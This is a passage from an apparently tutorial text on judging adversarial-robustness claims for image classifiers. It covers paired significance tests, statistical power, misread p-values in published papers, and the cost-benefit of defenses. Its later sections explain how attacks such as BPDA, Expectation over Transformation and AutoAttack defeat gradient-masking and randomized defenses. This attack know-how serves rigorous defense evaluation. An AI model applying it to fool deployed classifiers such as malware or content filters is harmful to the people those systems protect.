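The relative reduction in errors doesn't show how many errors there were to begin with. The baseline for the brain scans made only 20 errors, so removing 18 of them is a 90% reduction but a gain of only 1.1 points. That gain may be worth having in a nearly perfect system. But a 44% reduction can leave a model that fails on half of all attacked images, as in the invented example. Reporting both accuracies next to the gain lets readers calculate the reduction and see how many errors remain.

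### How many images a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For a paired comparison, power depends on the number of images, the size of the true gain, and how often the two models disagree.

Miller gives a general formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. For right-or-wrong outcomes, a 5% significance level and 80% power, it becomes

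$$n \approx 7.85\cdot\frac{q-d^2}{d^2}$$

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The first number in the bracket comes from the significance level and the second from the desired power. If two models disagree on 10% of images, detecting a true gain of five points takes about 300 images, two points about 2,000, and one point about 7,800. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the images needed.

With 1,280 images and the same 10% disagreement, the smallest true gain that a test detects 80% of the time is about 2.5 points. If the models disagree on 44% of images, as in the main example, it is about 5.2 points. With that much disagreement, a measured gain is significant from 3.75 points, but the true gain must be larger to be detected 80% of the time because measured gains scatter around it. If the true gain were exactly 3.75 points, the test would miss it in about half of all samples, because they would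 show a smaller gain.

If the models really differed by 40 points and disagreed as often as in the example, even 30 images would give a significant result about 95% of the time, so a power calculation is hardly necessary. Power starts to matter when the team compares its defense with a rival that is two points worse, or removes one component at a time to see which ones help. A test set large enough to detect the 40-point gain can be far too small for these comparisons.

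*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined this problem for language tasks. Its worked example for McNemar's test assumes that a new model is truly two percentage points better than an old one and that the two agree on 90% of test items. In simulations, the test's power was only about 25% with 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000.

Low power also inflates the gains that do reach significance. On 500 items, a true gain of two points reaches significance only when the sample happens to exaggerate it. In the simulation, the average significant result was 1.9 times the true gain, so a reader who saw only those results would put the gain at about four points. With 2,000 items, the average significant result was 1.1 times the true gain.

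Card and colleagues then estimated the smallest gain detectable with 80% power on several tasks in GLUE, a collection of language tests. For MRPC, with 1,725 test items, the detectable gain was 1.62 points, but papers that claimed a new best result on it reported an average gain of 0.63 points. For QQP, with 390,965 items, the detectable gain was 0.11 points and the average reported gain was 0.36. They estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements in their survey came from comparisons with adequate power. These figures depend on a statistical model of how often competing systems agree, and they describe the language models of 2020. MRPC is still a useful comparison for a defense paper because its test set is only somewhat larger than 1,280 items.

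Researchers have to do the power calculation before the experiment. Card and colleagues warn against computing power afterward from the observed gain, since that calculation adds no information beyond the p-value. They also warn against adding data until the test becomes significant. Someone who keeps testing after each new batch of images will eventually get a significant result even if the defense does nothing.

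### Two misread p-values

*Histopathological Classification of Breast Cancer Images* (Sheikh, Lee and Cho, 2020) compares a new network for classifying tissue images with an earlier one, DNet. On the BreakHis data set, McNemar's test gives p = 0.08. The paper therefore describes the two models as different "with a confidence level of 92%" and concludes that the new one can significantly outperform DNet.

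The 92% is 1 − 0.08, and it comes from the common mistake of reading a p-value as the probability of a hypothesis. The probability that a difference is real depends on how plausible it was beforehand and on the power of the test. If 10 of 100 proposed defenses really work, tests at the 5% level with 80% power will detect about 8 of them and will also flag 4 or 5 of the 90 that do nothing. Only about 64% of the results with p < 0.05 are then real.

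The counts behind the p-value of 0.08 are more informative than the p-value itself. The models disagreed on 204 of 1,472 pairs, with 115 in one direction and 89 in the other. If the larger count belongs to the new network, as the paper's claim implies, its gain is 1.8 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.1 to 3.7. The data are compatible with no gain and with a gain of more than three points. The p-value is also above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the word "significantly" is wrong by that standard.

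Even that interval is probably too narrow, because Sheikh and colleagues added up the tables from several experimental settings, and repeated results for the same image are not independent evidence. For their other data set, ICIAR2018, the combined table contains 364 pairs, but the test set has only 92 images, so most images must appear about four times. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data, which count a group of perfectly correlated results as a single observation. In his examples from real language-model tests, the clustered errors were up to three times as large as the ordinary ones.

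The BrainFusionNet paper reports a much smaller p-value, which readers can easily mistake for a sign of a large gain. In its abstract, the paper claims "statistical superiority" over every baseline, with p < 0.0001 for all comparisons. Against EfficientNet-B4, the net gain is 18 images out of 1,600. The interval for this gain excludes zero, so the two trained models probably do differ on images like these, but by about one percentage point.

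The claimed p-value is not quite right either. Chidambaram and Venugopal say they used the continuity-corrected form of the test. For 19 against 1, this gives 17²/20 = 14.45, which they print as 14.4. The corresponding p-value is about 0.00014, slightly above the 0.0001 they claim. The exact form would give 0.00004 and support the claim, but it is not the test they describe. Their p-values for the comparisons with the other three baselines are correct.

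Other numbers in the paper are inconsistent. The counts in the table of baselines imply that BrainFusionNet made two errors, but the text reports three, and three errors would lower the reduction in errors from 90% to 85%. A second table repeats the comparison with EfficientNet-B4, giving counts of 18 and 0 and a statistic of 14.08, but the paper's formula gives 16.06 for those counts.

One of these mistakes changes a conclusion. The paper compares the full model with a version that lacks the attention module, which directs the network to the relevant part of a scan. It reports 7 discordant images in favor of the full model and 1 against, with a statistic of 4.17 and a significant p-value of 0.041. The paper's own formula gives 3.125 and a p-value of 0.077, which is not significant. Readers can find these errors in a few minutes only because the paper prints the counts as well as the p-values.

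### Whether to keep the test, and what to print beside it

In 2016, the American Statistical Association published a statement on p-values in response to misreadings like these. The statement says that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, so the "92% confidence" is a misreading. A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result, so it would be a mistake to treat p < 0.001 as evidence of a large robustness gain. The statement adds that nobody should base a scientific conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

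Some statisticians have since proposed abandoning statistical significance. Card and colleagues think this would be premature. They accept that publication practices can undermine significance tests, but they point out that most comparisons in language research already have the structure of a test, even when researchers don't run one, because a paper compares a new model with an old one and argues that the new one is better. They add that a properly conducted test summarizes the result conveniently, and that sharing code and data and preregistering plans can fix many of the abuses.

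The 30-image example supports their view. If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least as lopsided as 6 to 1 among seven discordant images would occur one time in eight. A significance test therefore stops a researcher from announcing the 17-point gain as a discovery. A good interval also prevents this and shows the range of plausible gains, so it is the better choice if a paper has room for only one of them. For the 40-point gain, the interval starts at 37, so the p-value adds almost nothing.

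Advice on evaluating AI models has moved in the same direction. In 2024, when language model developers commonly printed the highest score in bold and gave no error bars, Miller proposed a table that lists, for each pair of models, the difference in score, its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between the two models' results. Bowyer and colleagues objected in 2025 to the method of calculating intervals on small test sets, but they recommended other methods rather than leaving the intervals out. According to the author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), papers should give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the main claims, and should avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

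In this format, the invented team would report that accuracy under its PGD attack rose from 10% to 50% on 1,280 images, a gain of 40.0 points (standard error 1.5, 95% interval 37.1 to 42.9, correlation 0.19), with b = 28 and c = 540. Under the checklist, authors should also state which source of variation their error bars capture. This interval, like the p-value, captures only the variation from the random choice of test images.

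## When does a gain of tens of points matter in practice?

The invented team measured a 40-point gain with an interval of about 37 to 43 points. Suppose for now that this gain is real and that no stronger attack would push the defended model below 50% accuracy. Whether anyone should use the defense still depends on what else is available, what an attacker can do against a model that is right half the time, and what the defense makes worse when nobody is attacking.

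### The gain over the best existing defense

The team compared its defense with no defense, which is a very easy baseline to beat. The undefended CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of unmodified images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones at ε = 8/255. On 2 April 2026 the ranking for this threat model contained 98 defended models, and 86 of them scored at least 40 points higher than the undefended network on attacked images. One of the 86 is the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, which now scores 44.04%, so a gain of 40 points over no defense has been possible for years.

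To find out whether a new defense is an advance, the team has to compare it with the best existing one under the same threat model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) presented the network that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, with 73.71% accuracy under attack. The second entry has 73.10% and the tenth 67.31%, so successive entries in the top ten are about 0.7 points apart on average. Across the top 50, the average gap is a third of a point. At 50%, the invented defense would rank 75th, almost 24 points behind the leader, and this comparison favors the invented defense because RobustBench uses stronger attacks than the team's PGD.

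Neighboring models on this list are too close to separate with 1,280 images. If two models disagree on 10% of images, a test needs about 16,000 images for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.7-point difference, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000. Small changes in procedure also matter at this scale. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests several ranked models on a fixed quarter of the test images and gets accuracies about half a point above the official ones. A team claiming a small lead should therefore rerun the rival model on the same images and with the same attacks as its own model, instead of copying the rival's accuracy from the ranking.

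The ranking may also be out of date. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still lists the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. However, Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the list may be missing a better defense. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack score alone, which puts MeanSparse, a modified version of the Bartoldson network, first with 75.28%. RobustBench places it second because another attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

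The best baseline depends on the data and the size of the network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the RobustBench leader scored 42.66% as of 3 April 2026, so 50% would beat the record by more than seven points. The leading CIFAR-10 network is very large, and its developers trained it on 300 million extra synthetic images. A company that can run only a small network would learn more by comparing against the best entry that uses the much smaller PreActResNet-18, which scored 58.50%.

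Gains of tens of points over the best existing defense may not be possible with present techniques. The scaling laws in *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, which relate accuracy under attack to model size, data and computation, predict that this accuracy will level off near 90% on CIFAR-10 even with unlimited computation. If so, a new defense can improve on the best existing one by at most about 16 points. A 40-point gain reported on this benchmark was almost certainly measured against an undefended model or a weak defense.

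### What an attacker can still do at 50%

Suppose an attacker needs to fool the model only once and can keep trying with new images. If the model's accuracy under attack is r and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − rᵏ, and the average number of attempts until the first success is 1/(1 − r). At 50% accuracy, the attacker has a 94% chance of succeeding within four attempts. The defense raises the average number of attempts from 1.1 to 2.

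| Accuracy under attack | Average attempts until success | Success within 4 attempts | Success within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (invented, undefended) | 1.1 | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 50% (invented, defended) | 2.0 | 94% | 99.9% |
| 73.7% (RobustBench leader) | 3.8 | 70% | 95% |
| 99% (hypothetical) | 100 | 4% | 10% |

An attacker who gets ten attempts breaches even the best defense on the ranking 95% of the time. A model would need 98.7% accuracy under attack to keep the chance of a breach in four attempts below 5%. A 40-point gain that raises accuracy under attack to 50% therefore offers little protection to a system that allows repeated attempts, such as an upload filter on a site with free accounts.

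The calculation assumes that each attempt uses a new image drawn at random and that the attempts are independent. If an attacker must use one particular image, such as a photograph of their own face, an attack that fails once may fail every time. The 50% then means that about half of such attackers never succeed. An attacker who can choose the image and has a copy of the model can do better than the table suggests. They can test images on the copy, where the defender doesn't see the failures, and submit only one that works. That single submission is almost certain to succeed.

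The gain matters much more when failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. If an attacker must fool the model on four images in a row and is caught at the first failure, the gain lowers their chance of success from 66% to 6%. The same gain made almost no difference to the attacker with unlimited attempts.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, work out when an attack is profitable. Let R be the attacker's reward for a success, F the penalty for a failure and O the cost of making an attempt. A rational attacker goes ahead if the success rate is above

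$$\frac{O+F}{R+F}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a successful attempt earns the attacker $100, a failure costs $200, and each attempt costs another $10. The attacker then breaks even at a success rate of 210/300, or 70%. Against the undefended model, where 90% of attempts succeed, the attacker earns an average of $60 per attempt. Against the defended model, where 50% succeed, the attacker loses an average of $60 per attempt, so the defense could end the attacks.

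If failure carries no penalty, the threshold in this example falls to 10% and the attacker continues to profit. Samsinger and colleagues expected penalties to be negligible in practice because most such attacks went unpunished, so a rational attacker would act on even a slight chance of success. The defender can change these incentives without making the model more robust. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, suggest asking for a credit card at sign-up, auditing a random sample of predictions and retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. These measures inconvenience honest users, but they can make a moderately robust model much more useful.

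### The cost in clean accuracy and computation

Most defenses make a model somewhat less accurate on unmodified inputs. In the invented example, suppose the undefended model classifies 95% of unmodified images correctly and the defended one 92%. The three-point loss is much smaller than the 40-point gain, but it raises errors on unmodified images by 60%, from 5 in every 100 to 8.

The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the baseline. The leading network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, only 1.1 points below the undefended network on the same list, but that undefended network is much smaller. The leader is 5.8 points below 99.50%, which Bunzel gives as the best clean accuracy of any undefended CIFAR-10 model.

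Bunzel measured the loss of clean accuracy for all 186 defended models in four RobustBench rankings, comparing each with an undefended network of the same or a similar design. Under the ℓ∞ threat models, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the matches are approximate because nobody had published a clean accuracy for the exact design. Using only exact matches changes the CIFAR-100 figure most, to 14.0 points. The averages are rough because Bunzel took the undefended accuracies from earlier publications, which may have used different training methods. Even so, a loss of three points would be small by comparison.

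Training also takes more computation. Seven-step PGD training needs seven gradient calculations to build each perturbation and one more to update the model, about eight times the work of ordinary training. Raff and colleagues estimate 100 to more than 1,000 times the work. That is far too high for the basic method, but the most robust models also use larger networks and more data. The leader uses 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in the CIFAR-10 training set. Some defenses also take a lot of computation to run, since a randomized defense may have to classify every input many times.

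### How common attacks have to be

A defended model makes more errors on ordinary inputs and fewer on attacked ones, so its total errors depend on the share of inputs that are attacked. With the invented accuracies, the expected errors on 10,000 inputs are as follows.

| Share of inputs attacked | Errors without the defense | Errors with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 585 | 842 |
| 7% | 1,095 | 1,094 |
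| 20% | 2,200 | 1,640 |

In the first row, 9,900 inputs are ordinary and 100 are attacked. The undefended model gets 5% of the ordinary inputs wrong (495) and 90% of the attacked ones (90). The defended model gets 8% of the ordinary inputs wrong (792) and 50% of the attacked ones (50). The defense therefore prevents 40 errors on attacked inputs but adds 297 on ordinary ones.

The break-even point follows from the two differences alone. If L is the loss of clean accuracy and G the gain under attack, the defense reduces total errors only when the attacked share is above

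$$\frac{L}{L+G}=\frac{3}{3+40}\approx 7\%$$

Samsinger and colleagues derive this rule and apply it to the larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, whose clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3% with adversarial training. By this rule, adversarial training reduces the network's errors only if attackers alter more than about 17% of the inputs.

When attacks are rare, even an ideal defense improves overall accuracy only if it loses very little accuracy on clean inputs. Raff and colleagues consider a case in which every attack succeeds against an ordinary model with 95% clean accuracy, while the robust model is as accurate under attack as on clean inputs. If 1% of inputs are attacks, the ordinary model is still right 94.05% of the time, so the robust model must give up less than one point of clean accuracy to do better.

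Both calculations treat all errors as equally harmful, which is often unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues point out that an error an attacker has chosen may do more harm than a random one, depending on the use. A bank that approves a loan by mistake may recover the money from an honest customer, but not from a fraudster who has moved it abroad. If an error under attack does m times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold becomes L/(L + mG). For the invented defense, it falls from 7% to 0.7% when m is 10. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, an error under attack has to do about 750 times as much harm as an ordinary one before the defense reduces total harm.

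Fixed costs raise the threshold further. At an attacked share of 20%, the defense prevents 560 errors per 10,000 inputs. If each error costs $1 and the defense costs an extra $100,000 to develop, the company recovers the money only after about 1.8 million inputs.

The share of inputs that are attacked is the hardest of these numbers to find. Researchers usually report accuracy when no inputs are attacked or when all of them are, and rates in between can be just as arbitrary. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) assumes in its main experiments that half of all queries are adversarial, but acknowledges that the true rate depends on the environment. Samsinger and colleagues think it could realistically be as low as 1%. Raff and colleagues looked for malicious attacks outside academia and found that most supposedly real-world cases did not qualify. *Auto-ART* found no prospective field studies of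 attacks on deployed systems, although it reviewed only nine sources. This lack of evidence does not show that attacks are rare, since victims may not notice or report them. Without better evidence, a company has to estimate the rate for its own system, for instance by auditing a random sample of inputs.

Antivirus software clearly justifies a robust model, because anyone can install the program and study it. Researchers who did this with a Cylance product found text that, when added to malicious files, made the product classify them as harmless. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in that case. They are less worried about someone altering a medical scan to change a diagnosis, because a person with that much access could more easily change the patient's record.

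### Choosing the smallest useful gain in advance

The same calculation can tell a team how large a gain it needs before it tests anything. Rearranging the break-even rule gives the smallest gain that makes the defense worthwhile, where ρ is the expected share of attacked inputs:

$$G_{\min}=\frac{L\,(1-\rho)}{m\,\rho}$$

Suppose the invented team expects attackers to alter 10% of the inputs, considers all errors equally serious and expects the defense to lower clean accuracy by three points. The defense then has to gain at least 27 points on attacked inputs to make up for that loss. The interval for the measured gain starts at 37.1, so all of it is above this minimum, which is a much stronger result than excluding zero. If the team expected attackers to alter only 5% of the inputs, the minimum would be 57 points, and the same highly significant gain would be too small.

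The team should write this minimum down before it sees the results. Someone who already knows that the gain is 40 points can easily find reasons why 35 is enough. The minimum also has to come from the intended use, so another company may reach a different number from the same data. If there is no particular intended use, a paper can report the gain, the clean loss and the break-even share, so that readers can compare the break-even share with their own circumstances.

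The loss of clean accuracy also needs a limit. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, call a protection mechanism effective only if its benefit exceeds one threshold and the loss of clean accuracy stays below another. In the invented case, where the attacked share is 10%, each point of clean accuracy lost takes nine points of gain to offset. A gain of 37.1 points, the lower end of the interval, therefore offsets a loss of about four points at most.

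### Testing whether clean accuracy has fallen too far

A small test can miss a serious loss in clean accuracy, so a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that a defense does no harm, though papers often treat it as proof. A non-inferiority test instead takes as its null hypothesis that the defended model is worse by at least a chosen margin. Rejecting that hypothesis supports the claim that the loss is smaller than the margin. An equivalence test uses two one-sided tests to show that the difference lies within the margin in both directions. For clean accuracy, the non-inferiority test is usually enough because an improvement is not a concern.

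Suppose the invented team runs both models on its 1,280 unmodified images. Only the undefended model is right on 64 images, and only the defended model is right on 26. The net loss is 38 images, or 3.0 points, with a standard error of 0.74 points. With a margin of four points, the measured loss is 1.4 standard errors below the margin, and the one-sided p-value is 0.08. The team has not shown that the loss is acceptable, even though its best estimate is a full point below the margin. With a margin of five points, the p-value would be 0.003.

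McNemar's test on the same counts gives a p-value below 0.001, so the clean loss is also statistically significant. With a five-point margin, the two tests would show that the loss is greater than zero and less than five points.

More data could resolve the inconclusive result, and testing clean images takes little compute because they need no attack. If the team ran both models on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and found the same percentages, the standard error would fall to 0.26 points and the test would easily confirm that the loss is below four points.

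Szyller and Asokan used equivalence tests to study combinations of defenses. They paired adversarial training with methods that help an owner prove that a model or its training data was stolen, and trained each combination ten times. They set the maximum acceptable loss at ten percentage points each for clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. For each result, they first checked for any difference with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. If they found one, they ran two one-sided tests to see whether it was within the limit.

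This procedure exposed a conflict between watermarking and robustness that was not visible from clean accuracy alone. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack fell from 82% to 65% when it was given a watermark, a set of specially labeled images that a model memorizes so that its owner can recognize it. The equivalence test gave a p-value close to 1, so it did not support the claim that the loss was within ten points.

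Szyller and Asokan's handling of clean accuracy is less convincing. For two of the three data sets, the equivalence tests with a ten-point margin gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.07, neither of which is significant. They then tried an 11-point margin, obtained 0.005 and 0.002, and concluded that there was no conflict. One extra point may make little practical difference, but changing the margin after seeing the results removes its protection against wishful thinking. Even a ten-point loss is large for many uses. A defense that lost ten points of clean accuracy and gained 40 points under attack would reduce total errors only if attackers altered more than 20% of the inputs.

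## Could a stronger attack remove the gain?

The last section assumed that no stronger attack would push the invented team's defended model below 50% accuracy. The team has little evidence for this, since it ran only PGD with one configuration. Suppose a second team, also invented, attacks both models again with more steps, several restarts and a loss function suited to the defense. It keeps the 8/255 budget and the same 1,280 images. The undefended model now classifies 90 images correctly (7.0%) and the defended one 100 (7.8%).

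| | Defended model right | Defended model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model right | 50 | 40 (b) | 90 |
| Undefended model wrong | 50 (c) | 1,140 | 1,190 |
| Total | 100 | 1,180 | 1,280 |

The stronger attack reduces the gain from 40 points to 0.8, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 2.2. McNemar's statistic is 10²/90, or about 1.1, and p is about 0.29. The undefended model classifies 38 fewer images correctly than it did under the weaker attack, and the defended model classifies 540 fewer.

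The team calculated its first p-value correctly, but it applied only to the team's own PGD attack. Under the new attack, the two models may well be equally accurate. The team's only mistake was presenting a result about one attack as an improvement in robustness in its abstract.

### Why a larger test set does not help

Measured robust accuracy counts an image as a success for the model even when the attack has merely missed a harmful perturbation. On a fixed set of test images, it is therefore

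$$\widehat{R}_A(f) = R(f) + M_A(f)$$

where R(f) is the worst-case robust accuracy of model f, and M_A(f) is the share of images on which attack A missed a harmful perturbation. M can't be negative, which is why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. For the gain, the same equation gives

$$\text{measured gain} = \big[R(f_D)-R(f_U)\big] + \big[M_A(f_D)-M_A(f_U)\big]$$

Suppose the second group's attack found a harmful perturbation for every image that has one. The team's PGD then missed harmful perturbations for 540 images (42.2%) on the defended model and 38 (3.0%) on the undefended one. The difference between these rates means that PGD's failures account for 39.2 points of the 40-point gain.

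A larger sample would not reduce this error, because it is a bias. If the team ran the same PGD attack on 128,000 images, the interval would narrow from about ±2.9 points to ±0.3 but still center on about 40.

The first experiment shows only that the undefended model's worst-case accuracy on these images is between 0% and 10%, and the defended model's is between 0% and 50%. The true gain on the 1,280 images could therefore be anything from −10 to +50 points. The second, better attack narrows this range to −7.0 to +7.8 points, which is more than any number of extra images could have narrowed it.

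The misses matter more because they can be more common on the defended model than on the undefended one. Researchers developed the standard attacks on ordinary networks, and some of the changes a defense makes to a network stop these attacks from working without removing the adversarial examples.

### Gradient masking

PGD uses the gradient to determine which way to move each color value. In gradient masking, the gradient is zero, wrong or very noisy, so PGD moves the values in unhelpful directions or not at all, and the model's answer stays correct.

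It can arise from something as trivial as the scale of a network's outputs. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities p. For the usual training loss, cross-entropy, the gradient for an image of class y is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the right class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p is close to 0. All the terms are then tiny, and the computer may round them to zero. Multiplying every score by 1,000 has this effect, although it doesn't change which class has the highest score.

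Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network that looked far more robust under one attack than under another. It classified 81.30% of unmodified images correctly, and an improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%. The same method lowered accuracy to 41.16% when it used a loss that ignores the scale of the network's scores and targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn. Anyone who ran only the first attack would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness by more than 38 points. The network's developers had reported 43.17%, so they had not been misled.

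*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, distinguishes three ways a defense's design can make gradients fail. Gradients can be missing or incorrect because the defense includes a step without a usable derivative, such as rounding. They can be random because the defense is random. They can also vanish or explode because the defense runs a very long computation, as when a generative model cleans the image in many small steps.

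Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for defenses that include a step without a usable derivative. The attacker runs the real defense to get the model's output, but replaces that step with a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. If the step only cleans an image, its output looks much like its input, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough to find an adversarial example over many iterations.

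Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to break thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031 (roughly 8/255). Under BPDA, accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50% at that budget, so the apparent gain of 30 points was actually a loss of about 20. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which had not prepared the network for a stronger one.

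### Attacking a randomized defense

A randomized defense can process the same image differently each time, so the gradient from one run is for a version of the model that may never recur. An attacker who follows that gradient finds a perturbation that works for one random draw but fails on the next.

The remedy is to average the gradient over many draws at every step of the attack, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If the defense applies a random transformation t before the classifier f, the attacker uses

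$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

where t₁ to t_k are k separate random draws. The number of draws can be small. Against a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network, Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step and reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

Another defense randomly resizes each image and pads its edges. Its developers tried an attack on a small set of fixed random patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack using EOT and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten tries.

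When a defense averages over random choices, an attack has to include that averaging in its own steps. Mixup Inference, for example, is a defense that blends the input with randomly chosen other images and averages the model's answers. The underlying network had 42.5% accuracy under attack, and the defense raised this to about 57% against its developers' own adaptive attack, which averaged several finished adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in each of 50 PGD steps, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. This cut the defense's gain from about 14.5 points to 1.4, and they thought more repetitions would lower the accuracy further.

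Averaging doesn't help if the attack optimizes the wrong objective. One detection method flagged inputs when the model's predictions were unusually sensitive to noise or unusually confident. Its developers had already tested it against PGD with EOT, but PGD tends to produce very confident errors, which the detector flags. Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective to matching the scores of an ordinary image from another class, still using EOT. The detector then caught none of the adversarial examples.

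Randomness can also cause errors without an attack. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomized classifier that got the same unmodified image wrong 5% to 10% of the time. Someone could defeat it by submitting that image repeatedly until it was misclassified.

### AutoAttack and the worst case for each image

Croce and Hein argue that defense papers often go wrong because researchers must choose the attack and its settings anew each time. Their answer is AutoAttack, which keeps the same settings for every model. For deterministic models, its four components are:

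- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a loss called DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes one after another.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes, keeps the ones that help, and needs no gradients. It may query the model 5,000 times per image.

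Auto-PGD sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget to explore the whole permitted region, and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best perturbation found so far. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 of 43 models.

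The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deals with the scaling problem described above. Its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{r-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

r is the highest score of any wrong class, z_y is the score of the correct class, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 scales the numerator and the denominator equally, so the loss and its gradient are as useful as before.

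None of the four attacks is reliable alone. On the model where it did worst, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best attack did. The largest gaps for the others were 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for Auto-PGD with DLR.

AutoAttack therefore counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all four. This is stricter than a table with one accuracy per attack, even if the reader looks only at the lowest number. Let s be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly under attack A, and 0 otherwise. Then

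$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{A}\,s_{i,A}\;\le\;\min_{A}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_{i,A}$$

Accuracy under the worst attack for each image can be lower than the lowest accuracy in the table. If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy, together they leave 50% if they break the same images and 0% if they break entirely different ones. A table that lists each attack's accuracy separately doesn't show how much the broken images overlap.

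The best single attack and the combination of attacks often give similar accuracy. On one of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 models, accuracy was 31.19% under the best single attack and 29.35% under the combination, while on many others the difference was below 0.1 points. Carlini and colleagues still recommend reporting the worst case for each image, partly because it prevents a meaningless draw when two defenses each do better against a different attack. Reporting the worst case also removes the need to correct for many separate tests.

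Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. Later researchers have tried to improve on it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), for example, uses a program to assemble the combination of attacks. RobustBench therefore lists both a defense's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which may be lower if another attack was more effective.

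### When researchers re-attacked published defenses

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within each paper's own threat model. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

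By 2020, most papers included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defenses from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and broke every one using existing techniques. Most of the defenses did not measurably improve the accuracy of the underlying model. They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate how often defenses fail in general.

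Croce and Hein ran one fixed procedure, AutoAttack, on every model they could obtain or retrain. It found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic models. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the one exception, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used 180 restarts.

Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that they tested at ε = 8/255, sixteen lost less than six points of accuracy, if any. The other nine lost between 11.5 and 40 points, and three of them ended below 0.3%. Mądry and colleagues' network, one of the sixteen, fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. One of the nine fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%, which took it from almost 22 points above that network to more than 7 points below it.

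These results are a reason for the invented team to worry about its 40 points, but they aren't evidence that every large gain is false. Adversarially trained networks with ordinary gradients usually lost only a few points under stronger attacks. A team that adds an unusual preprocessing step, activation function or source of randomness should expect a much wider range of outcomes.

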